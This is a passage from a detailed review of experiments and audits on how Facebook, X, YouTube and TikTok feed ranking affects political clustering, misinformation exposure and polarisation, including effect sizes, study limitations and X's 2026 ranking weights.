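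Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset on news links, without Meta's involvement. They found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than at other times. That period included 51 of the 91 days of Guess and colleagues' experiment, which had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that a considerable part of this difference could be due to the emergency measures.

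How much of the difference the emergency measures explain depends on assumptions. If 10 in every 100 posts in a chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources, a ranked feed with 40.9% less would have 5.9. If the measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the ranked feed would have had 7.8 without them, or 22% less than the chronological one. The measures would have to have lowered the share by 41% to explain the entire difference. The ordinary ranked feed therefore probably did show less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but the difference could be as little as half of what Guess and colleagues reported. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with two or more reports against them.

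Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, draws on a leaked memo from the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. The memo describes 12 of the 63 measures. Some used software to estimate how likely a post was to contain hate speech or incitement, and demoted it in proportion. Others demoted publishers with low scores for news quality, or posts with keywords about voter fraud. Facebook switched off the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and several others in December, then brought them back after the attack on 6 January 2021. Some of the measures were therefore not in force during the last weeks of the experiment.

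Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed them widely among themselves, according to Courthouse News. Meta told the editor it had been forthcoming. Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results. They had written in the original paper that the findings might differ under another ranking system.

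The dispute is mainly about misinformation, but it could extend to clustering by leaning. Most of the false stories circulated in the conservative part of the news, so a measure that demoted them would also have removed like-minded news from conservatives' feeds and made ranking look less segregating than usual. Consistent with this, Messing noticed that ranking gave both sides a more liberal mix of news than their contacts had posted. González-Bailón and colleagues used data from the same months, so the emergency feed may also partly explain the small effect of ranking in their article-level figures.

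There is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. Among participants in Nyhan and colleagues' study who had the ordinary feed, about 53.7% of posts came from like-minded sources throughout the experiment, with no visible shift after the election. The measures did not noticeably change the political mix of the whole feed, but they could still have changed the political news within it, which is too small a part to move the total.

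### What three months can rule out

Nyhan and colleagues' estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight measures, though they had not preregistered this analysis. An effect of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. If seeing a third fewer like-minded posts had made the average American user's political attitudes much milder within three months, the experiment would have detected it.

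Participants saw 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only three or four of these would have been political if the share matched the median user's feed, where about 7% of posts are political. They could still get political content from television, conversation and other websites.

A smaller effect could also add up. Suppose the ranked feed raised affective polarisation by 0.01 standard deviations every three months and the increases did not fade. After ten years the total would be 0.4 standard deviations, which is large. No experiment of this kind would detect the three-month effect, since the smallest effect on affective polarisation that Nyhan and colleagues could detect in their sample was 0.019. There is no evidence that effects accumulate like this, and many effects of persuasion fade within weeks, but the experiments don't settle the question.

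Each experiment also changed the feed of some individuals while the people around them kept the ordinary one. Participants with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found in a ranked feed and shared. Politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in the newsletter Never Met a Science, considers this a fundamental limit, because even an experiment of this size could not vary the platform's history or its effect on the people who make the content. If ranking rewards angrier posts and writers respond by producing more of them, people with a chronological feed see those posts too.

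The timing may also have masked effects. Wagner thought polarisation was least likely to fall during an election campaign, and in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, says that attitudes change slowly. Malhotra also stresses that the results apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020. Another experiment from the project had people deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. It drew on 19,857 Facebook and 15,585 Instagram users, and again attitudes did not change. Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott, who led it, had found some evidence in 2018 that a month without Facebook before the midterm elections reduced polarisation. Gentzkow told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that people may already be so aware of politics in a presidential year that the platforms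 add little.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), the project's researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of some of 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks before the election, and again detected no effect on polarisation.

Meta drew a broader conclusion from the experiments. Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that they added to evidence showing little sign that key features of its platforms "alone" cause harmful affective polarisation. *Science* objected to Clegg's interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Hardly anyone who studies the subject had claimed that social media was the only cause, so the word "alone" makes the statement easy to defend but not very informative.

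For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded posts, and they warn that increasing them might have a larger effect. All of their participants were also existing Facebook users. If the ranked feed changes people's views in their first months on a platform, and the change lasts, an experiment that switches the feed off years later would not detect it. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between people who had joined early and late, which is weak evidence against this. A 2023 experiment on X found effects of the ranked feed that persisted after users went back to the chronological one, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

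## Feed experiments on Twitter and X, 2022 to 2026

The Facebook experiments took ranking away from people who had used it for years, but Twitter had a group of users who had never had it. When the company introduced its ranked home feed in 2016, it kept a random sample of accounts on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) used that sample, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure which politicians gained from ranking. Their study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2022.

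Researchers compared 46.5 million Twitter users who had the ranked feed with 11.6 million who had never received a recommended tweet in their feeds, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. They measured how much further tweets from each party's politicians reached in the first group. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 users of the chronological feed see a party's tweets, and 15 in every 1,000 users of the ranked feed do, ranking amplifies the party by 50%. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more from ranking than the mainstream left. In the United States, ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources.

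Twitter commissioned the study by Huszár and colleagues and paid one of the researchers as a consultant, but the result was unlikely to please the company. The study provides little evidence about clustering because the researchers counted readers without regard to their politics. Ranking that brings a conservative senator extra readers makes those readers' feeds more uniform if they are conservatives and more mixed if they are liberals. The researchers also did not measure anyone's opinions.

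### Turning ranking on and turning it off

By 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed (the "For you" tab) and a chronological one (the "Following" tab), so outsiders could run a feed experiment without the company's help by paying people to use one or the other. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues did this in the summer of 2023, more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company, and published the results in *Nature* as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

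The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The first survey had 6,043 participants, and 4,965 of them also completed the last one, on average seven weeks later. Participants each received $2.50 for staying on their randomly assigned feed, and 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Data from a browser extension that some participants installed showed 89% compliance.

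Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore tested the effect of turning ranking on for people who started on the chronological feed, and of turning it off for people who started on the ranked feed. The Facebook experiment could test only the effect of turning ranking off.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then ranked | Ranked throughout | Ranked, then chronological |
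|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of Republican issues among their priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Have no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

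Turning ranking on moved people towards conservative positions on all three political questions, by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Turning it off changed none of the answers by more than about a point. Issues counted as Republican if Republicans tend to rank them highly, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning ranking off moved it 0.02 in the same direction, well within chance. Three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment, so an equally large shift in the liberal direction (−0.12) would have been easy to see.

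Turning ranking on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarisation. On a scale combining the two, the estimated effects were −0.004 standard deviations for turning it on and 0.002 for turning it off. People came to worry more about immigration or to doubt the case against Trump without changing party or feeling colder towards the other party. The shift in opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample is too small to test that difference reliably.

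### What the ranked feed contained

The browser extension also saved the first 100 posts each person would see in each feed. It was run by 784 people at the start of the experiment and 599 at the end. A language model, Llama 3, labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones.

| Share of all posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
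|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking more than halved the share of posts from news outlets and raised the share from activists and entertainers. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample that was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. But ranking increased conservative posts by about a fifth, compared with 3% for liberal posts.

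The cause of this tilt is uncertain. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers behind the 2021 comparison of four platforms, told Science Media Centre Spain that the software promotes whatever engages people, and that in this setting engaging political posts happened to be conservative (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Gauthier and colleagues do not rule out that the owner's preferences also contributed. Huszár and colleagues found a rightward tilt years before Musk bought Twitter, so one can occur without his ownership, though his ownership could have made it larger.

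### Follows that outlast the feed

Turning ranking on changed users' opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues propose that this is because the ranked feed changes whom users follow. It shows users posts by activists they don't follow, and some users then follow those activists. The activists' posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so switching back to that feed doesn't remove them.

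To test the middle step, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The two groups had 270 and 286 members, so the gap amounts to about ten people. The increase was clearest in follows of conservative activists, at 0.18 standard deviations. Turning ranking on had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed, and turning it off had no significant effect on follows of any kind of account.

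Only conservative activists gained followers, which is a little odd because ranking raised the share of posts from liberal activists by about as much (3.1 percentage points, against 2.8 for conservatives). Perhaps the Democrats in the sample already followed the liberal activists they wanted to follow.

Finally, the researchers compared both groups' chronological feeds at the end of the seven weeks, including those of people who were using the ranked feed. A chronological feed depends on the accounts a person follows, so any difference had to come from new follows. Among people who had switched to ranking, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5), an increase of 60%. No such difference had existed before the experiment.

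Those figures imply an increase from 15% to 24%, which does not take many follows. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, 15 of them conservative, and then follows three conservative activists who each post four times a day. Of the 112 posts that now arrive daily, 27 (24%) are from conservative accounts. Reposts can add to this. In a set of Twitter feeds recorded in February 2023, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) counted about 12,200 accounts in the chronological feeds, about 4,800 of which appeared only through retweets.

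Gauthier and colleagues also report 6.1 points (28%) more posts from conservative activists in the chronological feed. That would mean such posts made up about 22% of the feed beforehand, but all conservative accounts together made up only 15%. The estimate probably refers to activists of every leaning, who did supply about 22% of posts.

The evidence for persistence is indirect, because nobody in the experiment turned ranking on and then off again. The researchers inferred that newly followed activists would remain in a chronological feed because people who had just started using ranking followed more conservative activists, and people who gave up ranking after long use did not unfollow accounts in noticeable numbers. The first table is consistent with this inference, since after seven weeks people who had switched to ranking gave answers to the three political questions close to those of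 people who had used it all along.

Opinions could also persist on their own. Someone whom the ranked feed had persuaded in 2021 that crime was the main issue would not necessarily change their mind when the feed changed in 2023. This would produce the same asymmetry even if the follow network played no part, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Either way, the finding could explain why turning off ranking on Facebook in 2020 had no detectable effect on attitudes, though nobody has tested the effect of turning it on there.

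Who users follow affects clustering, whether or not it changes their opinions. On X in 2023, users followed some accounts because of the ranked feed, so comparing the ranked and chronological feeds at a single moment understates the effect of ranking over time.

### One shift to the right, two feeds still apart

The ranked feed showed Democrats more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, the opposite of what would be expected if ranking confined users to their own side.

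| Conservative share of political posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Gap between the two groups | 47.0 points | 44.9 points |

For Democrats, ranking raised the amount of cross-cutting content by about 70%, from a low base. For Republicans and independents, it slightly increased the amount of content that most of them would consider like-minded. Ranking shifted both groups' feeds in the same direction, and the gap between them, calculated here by subtraction, narrowed by only two points.

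The accounts people already followed explain far more of that distance. More than nine in ten political posts that Democrats saw were not conservative, with or without ranking. In the 2020 Facebook results, like-minded content also remained the majority of people's feeds after ranking was removed. Comparing feeds with and without ranking has the weakness described above, since earlier ranking had influenced whom these people followed.

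Activists are an exception. For both groups of users, ranking promoted activists from their own side more than those from the other side. A Democrat's ranked feed therefore had more conservative posts overall but boosted liberal activists more than conservative ones. Whether that counts as more or less clustering depends on whether one looks at the average post or at activists' posts.

Ranking may have affected follow networks differently from feeds. If the new followers of conservative activists were mainly Republicans and independents, whose opinions also shifted, ranking made their networks more uniform while making Democrats' feeds more mixed. This is a guess, because the estimates for new follows average over all participants.

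Finally, these counts treat every conservative post alike. A post that a Democrat reads with interest raises the cross-cutting share as much as one the algorithm selects because it provokes angry replies. Democrats' views barely changed during seven weeks with more conservative posts, so the extra posts persuaded few of them.

### How far the results can be trusted

The two halves of the experiment contained different sorts of people because participants had chosen their own starting feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college graduates (63% against 56%), and more of them used X for hard news. Randomisation within each half makes each estimate valid for its own group, but regular users of the ranked feed might have reacted differently from the chronological users if they had also started without it.

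Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on these characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They could not reweight for traits they had not measured. For example, people who switch away from a default may want more control and may react differently to recommended posts. The "on" estimate comes from the quarter of users who had opted out of ranking, so it may be too large or too small for everyone else.

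The statistical evidence for a shift on each of the three topics is modest, with p-values of 0.016 for policy priorities, 0.026 for the Trump investigations and 0.007 for Ukraine. The researchers tested seven summary outcomes, and a strict correction for that number would require a p-value of about 0.007. The Ukraine result is borderline by that standard, and the other two miss it. The combined index, which the researchers built to address the problem of testing several outcomes, meets the standard with a p-value of 0.004, so the general shift to the right is better supported than the shift on any one topic.

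The evidence on feeds comes from far fewer people than the evidence on opinions. Of the 599 people who ran the extension at the end, about 145 would have started on the chronological feed if they resembled the full sample. That leaves about 70 people in each of the two groups compared to get the 60% increase. The confidence interval is therefore wide, and the true increase could well be 30% or less. The result on follows, which comes from a larger group and has a p-value of 0.015, is in the same direction.

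The experiment also provides little evidence about other times and places, because it covered only American users in one summer. Gauthier and colleagues note that X could have changed its software during the study without their knowing. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid, who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the study included only regular users, so it doesn't show how the feed affects new ones. If the feed's effect depends on first exposure, new users are the most important group to study.

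*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses records of who retweeted whom to simulate X's users switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one. Simulated engagement rose rather than fell in about a third of the months covered, which suggests that timing can reverse some effects of a feed. The simulation estimates whom people follow from their retweets in the previous month, and it concerns engagement, not politics. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with a single seven-week estimate.

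### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds as X had built them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed one part of the ranked feed to test whether posts that express contempt for the other party make people feel colder towards it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) had described the full design a year earlier. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts to a server whenever they opened the For You feed. There, a language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the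 parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then returned the feed in a new order, which took about three seconds.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For the first three days, nobody's feed changed. Over the next week, one group saw hostile posts pushed far down the feed, and another saw extra hostile posts from their own political side. Each had its own control group. The extension did not delete any posts. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News that this was deliberate, because removing posts might raise concerns about censorship.

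Before the change, 32% of the posts people viewed were about politics or social issues. A third of those, or roughly one in ten of all posts viewed, were hostile. Moving hostile posts down in the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91%, and adding hostile posts raised it by 23%.

By the end, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Short surveys inside the feed showed slightly larger differences and also recorded more anger and sadness among people who saw more hostile posts. Those emotions had faded by the final survey.

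Piccardi and colleagues equate the two changes in warmth with about three years of the national trend in partisan dislike, which implies a trend of 0.7 points a year. The comparison makes a two-point change on a 100-point scale sound large. The experiments don't show how long the change would last, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if neither had any effect.

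The groups did not differ significantly in time spent on X, reposts or likes, although the sample may have been too small to detect a small drop in engagement. Nearly three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on what they saw.

These results look at odds with those of Gauthier and colleagues, who found that X's feed had no effect on affective polarisation. One possible explanation is that X's ranking added much less hostile material than Piccardi's team removed. In 2023 ranking raised the political share of the feed by less than four percentage points. If a third of the extra political posts were hostile, as in the 2024 feeds, ranking added about one hostile post in every hundred, whereas Piccardi's team removed nearly ten. They also found that hostile posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, so ranking by engagement would favour politics in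 general more than hostility in particular. The effect of X's feed on feelings could easily be too small to detect, even if a feed built to suppress hostility would change them.

The experiment is relevant to clustering mainly because it shows that partisan animosity can change separately from it. Nobody gained or lost a contact during that week, and people who saw fewer hostile posts did not have to read more from the other side. Their feelings changed because the tone of the feed changed. An engineer could apparently reduce partisan dislike on X without making anyone's network more politically mixed.

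Researchers can use the same method on other sites. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes an extension that reorders feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, and a field experiment that compares five alternative rankings with the ordinary feed. Four of the five are designed to reduce polarisation.

### X's feed in late 2026

X has rebuilt much of its feed since these experiments. It released new code in January 2026, and Musk promised updates every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The feed still orders posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses. On 13 August X added to the release the weights it was using and the code that filters posts. Copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026).

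The weights change every few weeks. The latest figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, posted on 3 December by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. They are his interpretation, and he notes that at least one switch in the ranking code is not public. This is a selection from his post.

| Predicted response | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
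| New follow that comes from the post | 4 |
| Reply between two people who follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The negative weights are far larger than the positive ones, but the software multiplies each by a probability that is usually tiny. If the predicted chance that a user will tap "not interested" rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, the post loses 0.11 points, as much as it would lose if the chance of a like fell by 16 percentage points. If people tend to tap "not interested" on posts from the other party, the ranked feed will quickly hide such posts, but if they mostly reply in anger, it may show more of them. Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" has grown from −43.2 in August, so any such hiding effect is now stronger.

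Other changes give more weight to a user's existing network. In July X began to favour posts from mutual followers, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. It also began to place replies from people the user follows higher under a post, according to Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. Where mutual followers share their politics, this would make the ranked feed more uniform. In Mick's reading, the feed still shows strangers' original posts, but not their reposts or replies.

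In October Musk outlined models that predict how long a user will view a post and whether they will read it to the end. X has not explained when it will use them or how much they will count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The change could show users more posts from political opponents if they read opponents' long arguments without liking them. But long denunciations by their own side might hold their attention just as well.

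The weight for new follows is the most relevant to the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues proposed. A predicted follow adds as much to a post's score as five or six predicted likes, so the software favours posts from accounts the user is likely to start following.

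## Video feeds that choose almost everything, 2019 to 2026

On Facebook and X, a user's feed depends heavily on the accounts they follow, and ranking can in turn change whom they follow. Following matters much less on TikTok, which opens on its For You feed. Software picks almost all the videos there, and people can watch for hours without following anybody. If personalised software can separate left-leaning from right-leaning users without a follow network, the effect should appear on TikTok.

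YouTube's software chooses only some of the videos people watch. It suggests videos on the homepage and in a sidebar next to each video, where the top suggestion is marked "up next". Viewers also search, subscribe to channels and follow links from other websites. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites browsing records in which people often reached political videos through such links.

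### How an audit account works

Outsiders cannot see what TikTok or YouTube showed a particular person, so researchers create artificial users, called audit accounts or sock puppets, and record what the platform recommends to them. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues used this method during the presidential campaign.

Every week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, the researchers created 21 accounts, each on its own Android phone. The accounts had common American names and ages between 22 and 24. False GPS coordinates and network addresses made each phone appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. At the end of each week, the researchers reset the phones to factory settings.

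They then conditioned 18 of the 21 accounts, which means giving the algorithm a viewing history that leaned toward one party. Each account watched one minute each of up to 400 videos from channels that supported that party. The researchers had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes to keep the two sides comparable. The other three accounts, all in Georgia, skipped this step and served as neutral users.

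After a day's pause, the accounts opened the For You feed. They watched ten videos for up to ten seconds each, waited an hour and repeated this for six days while the researchers recorded every video. Three language models then read the transcripts and labelled each political video as for or against one of the parties, or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. Pro-Republican or anti-Democratic videos counted as Republican-aligned, and pro-Democratic or anti-Republican videos as Democratic-aligned. Three political science students labelled 500 transcripts to check the models.

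Platforms learn from users who skip a video that irritates them, search for something else or close the app out of boredom, and audit accounts do none of this. After conditioning, the TikTok accounts watched every video for ten seconds, so they sent no further signal about their politics. Political videos surged in their feeds after the conditioning and then became less frequent, though they stayed more common than in the neutral accounts' feeds. A partisan who kept lingering on political videos might have had a narrower feed, and a less interested person might have had a broader one.

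One advantage of the uniform behaviour is that if two accounts act identically except for the videos they watched on the first day, differences between their feeds must come from chance or from how the platform responds to those videos.

### From rabbit holes to real viewers

The first worry about YouTube was that its recommendations led people towards extremes. In 2018 Zeynep Tufekci, the sociologist who had commented on Facebook's 2015 study, argued in the New York Times that the recommendations kept getting more extreme, moving from Trump rallies to white supremacist rants and from jogging to ultramarathons. Researchers call this pattern a rabbit hole, whereas a filter bubble only requires that the suggestions match the viewer's political leaning.

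In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues published a study of more than 330,000 videos from 349 YouTube channels and nearly six million people who had commented on them. Commenters on moderately radical channels often moved on to "alt-right" ones, and YouTube frequently recommended channels along the same path. But it did not recommend alt-right channels directly from mainstream media channels. Comment records also cannot show whether people moved because of a recommendation or because their views had changed.

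Many other early studies did not test personalised recommendations. According to *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, most ignored the user's history, and only two used a browser plug-in to track real users and the recommendations they received.

Browsing records of real viewers showed that their consumption of radical videos did not, on average, increase over time or during a session, and that it correlated with what they read elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that viewers of extreme channels tended to subscribe to them already. In the same year, Haroon and colleagues reported that up-next recommendations to automated accounts became only slightly more extreme along the chain.

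The early critics may still have been right about the YouTube of their time. In 2019 the company changed its algorithm, and it said the change cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system to check.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Recording recommendations does not measure how much the recommender changes what people watch. Suppose an audit account follows YouTube's suggestions and a tenth of the videos it watches are far-right. If the person it imitates would have chosen far-right videos a fifth of the time on their own, following the suggestions halves the share.

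Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues built this comparison into their experiment in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They took 125 histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Ninety-three came from heavy viewers of far-right news channels, who are rare, and 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news.

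For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos from the real person's history. Of the other three, one took the top sidebar suggestion, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers ran the experiment two or three times per history on average, totaling 1,304 runs.

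They scored each video by its channel's politics, with zero as the average and positive scores for the right. The standard deviation was 0.08, and videos above 0.16 counted as far-right. The table shows how much further right the real person's choices were than the videos each rule selected. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Rule after the first 60 videos | Gap in leaning score | Gap in standard deviations |
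|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar suggestion | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar suggestion | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage suggestion | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three rules led to less partisan viewing than the person's own choices. The gap was small for centrist viewers and widened with the number of far-right videos in the first half. A smaller experiment with far-left histories gave similar results. Runs of several far-right videos in quick succession, which earlier work had linked to more far-right viewing later, did not make the recommender overreact. After such a run, the accounts that followed recommendations moved even further from what the real person went on to watch.

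Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a viewer's taste changes. They had accounts watch 30 far-right videos and then switch to a centrist viewer's history. After about 30 more videos, the accounts' sidebar suggestions looked like those of any centrist viewer. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 videos. When the far-right phase lasted 120 videos, the sidebar adjusted just as fast but the homepage took longer. At least on YouTube, the feedback loop between clicks and recommendations can therefore also lead viewers away from far-right videos if they start clicking on something else.

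The researchers conclude that viewers' preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that recommendations, if anything, make their viewing more moderate. The experiment is good evidence against the rabbit hole theory, but it has two limitations as evidence about clustering. As with the follow lists behind a chronological feed, earlier recommendations had probably influenced the histories that the accounts copied. Recommendations can also be more moderate than a viewer's own choices and still come from the viewer's political side. For example, a bot with a far-right history might get mostly right-leaning videos, and this would count as moderation.

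The scores also apply to whole channels, and about a fifth of videos had no score. The accounts did months of viewing in two or three days, which might have changed how YouTube responded.

### Changing the recommendations

Liu and colleagues tested how more one-sided recommendations would affect real people. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and drew suggestions from YouTube's recommendation network. Their four studies included 8,883 Americans.

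In the first three studies, participants watched a starting video and then chose from four suggestions, up to four times. A balanced system offered two videos from each side, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one picked at random.

Under the slanted system, conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than under the balanced system, while liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. Under both systems, people picked their own side's videos 4 to 5 points more often than if they had chosen at random.

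The slanted system hardly changed attitudes. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), it shifted conservatives by 0.03 in one of the three studies, and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, also in one study. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving up one step on each five-point question. The other effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers found no consistent effect on affective polarisation. The studies could reliably detect policy shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04.

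This treatment was weaker than "three to one" sounds, because the recommendations favored the side of the last video watched rather than the first. A viewer who picks at random has a 75% chance of choosing the starting side at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, 12 points above the balanced system, or about half a video more from the starting side over four choices. The small effect on opinions is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence about a feed that keeps one side dominant for months.

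The fourth study controlled viewing more tightly, giving 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect, although moderates shifted modestly depending on whether they watched liberal or conservative videos. Because participants could not choose their videos, the study was more like autoplay than browsing.

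One-sided suggestions did not reliably keep people watching either. In one study they added 7.3 minutes of viewing for moderates who started with a liberal video, and in another they cut 4.9 minutes for moderates who started with a conservative one. The average session was 23 minutes. The real recommendations the team collected did not get more extreme along the chain, but they were not personalised, so the result does not cover recommendations based on a viewer's history.

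### TikTok in the 2024 campaign

Of the 567 runs in the TikTok audit, 323 lasted long enough to be included. Some of the others ended early because TikTok suspended the accounts as bots, and some because the internet connection failed. The accounts in the included runs received more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks.

Accounts conditioned toward either party got more of that party's videos than neutral accounts did, and they got more as the election approached. Because each account lasted only a week, this trend means that new partisan accounts in October received more one-sided feeds than new ones in May, not that individual feeds grew more one-sided over those months. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that users' tastes may have polarised as the vote neared, or that the platform may have changed. An increase in campaign videos could also explain the trend.

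The feeds skewed toward Republican-aligned videos. Accounts seeded with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts seeded with Democratic ones, and the Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. These figures appear to be gaps in percentage points. Suppose Republican accounts get 84% of their political videos from their own side and 7% from the other, and Democratic accounts get 72% and 15%. On the scale from −1 (all Democratic-aligned) to +1 (all Republican-aligned), they score +0.77 and −0.57. The two scores would sum to zero if the feeds treated both sides equally, but these sum to +0.20, which is about the skew the audit reports.

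Most of the opposing videos recommended to Democratic accounts were attacks on Democrats. Of all the partisan videos these accounts received, 14.2% attacked Democrats and 2.9% praised Republicans. For Republican accounts, 5.8% attacked Republicans and 2.3% praised Democrats. About 83% of the partisan videos in Democratic accounts' feeds therefore came from their own side, compared with about 92% for Republicans. After a day of one-sided viewing, both groups had mostly one-sided political feeds, which matters more for clustering than the difference between the parties that made headlines. Ranking on X had also shown Democrats more conservative posts.

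Most of the videos the accounts watched were not political. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which were 22.8% of the unique videos, and at most a fifth of those took a side. Students also watched samples of videos without transcripts. Fewer of these were political, but the political ones had a similar balance between the parties to those with transcripts, so the missing transcripts probably did not create the skew. The audit provides no evidence about political videos in Spanish.

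### What could explain the skew

Three explanations remain open: a rule or setting inside TikTok, the supply of videos, and the behaviour of the audience.

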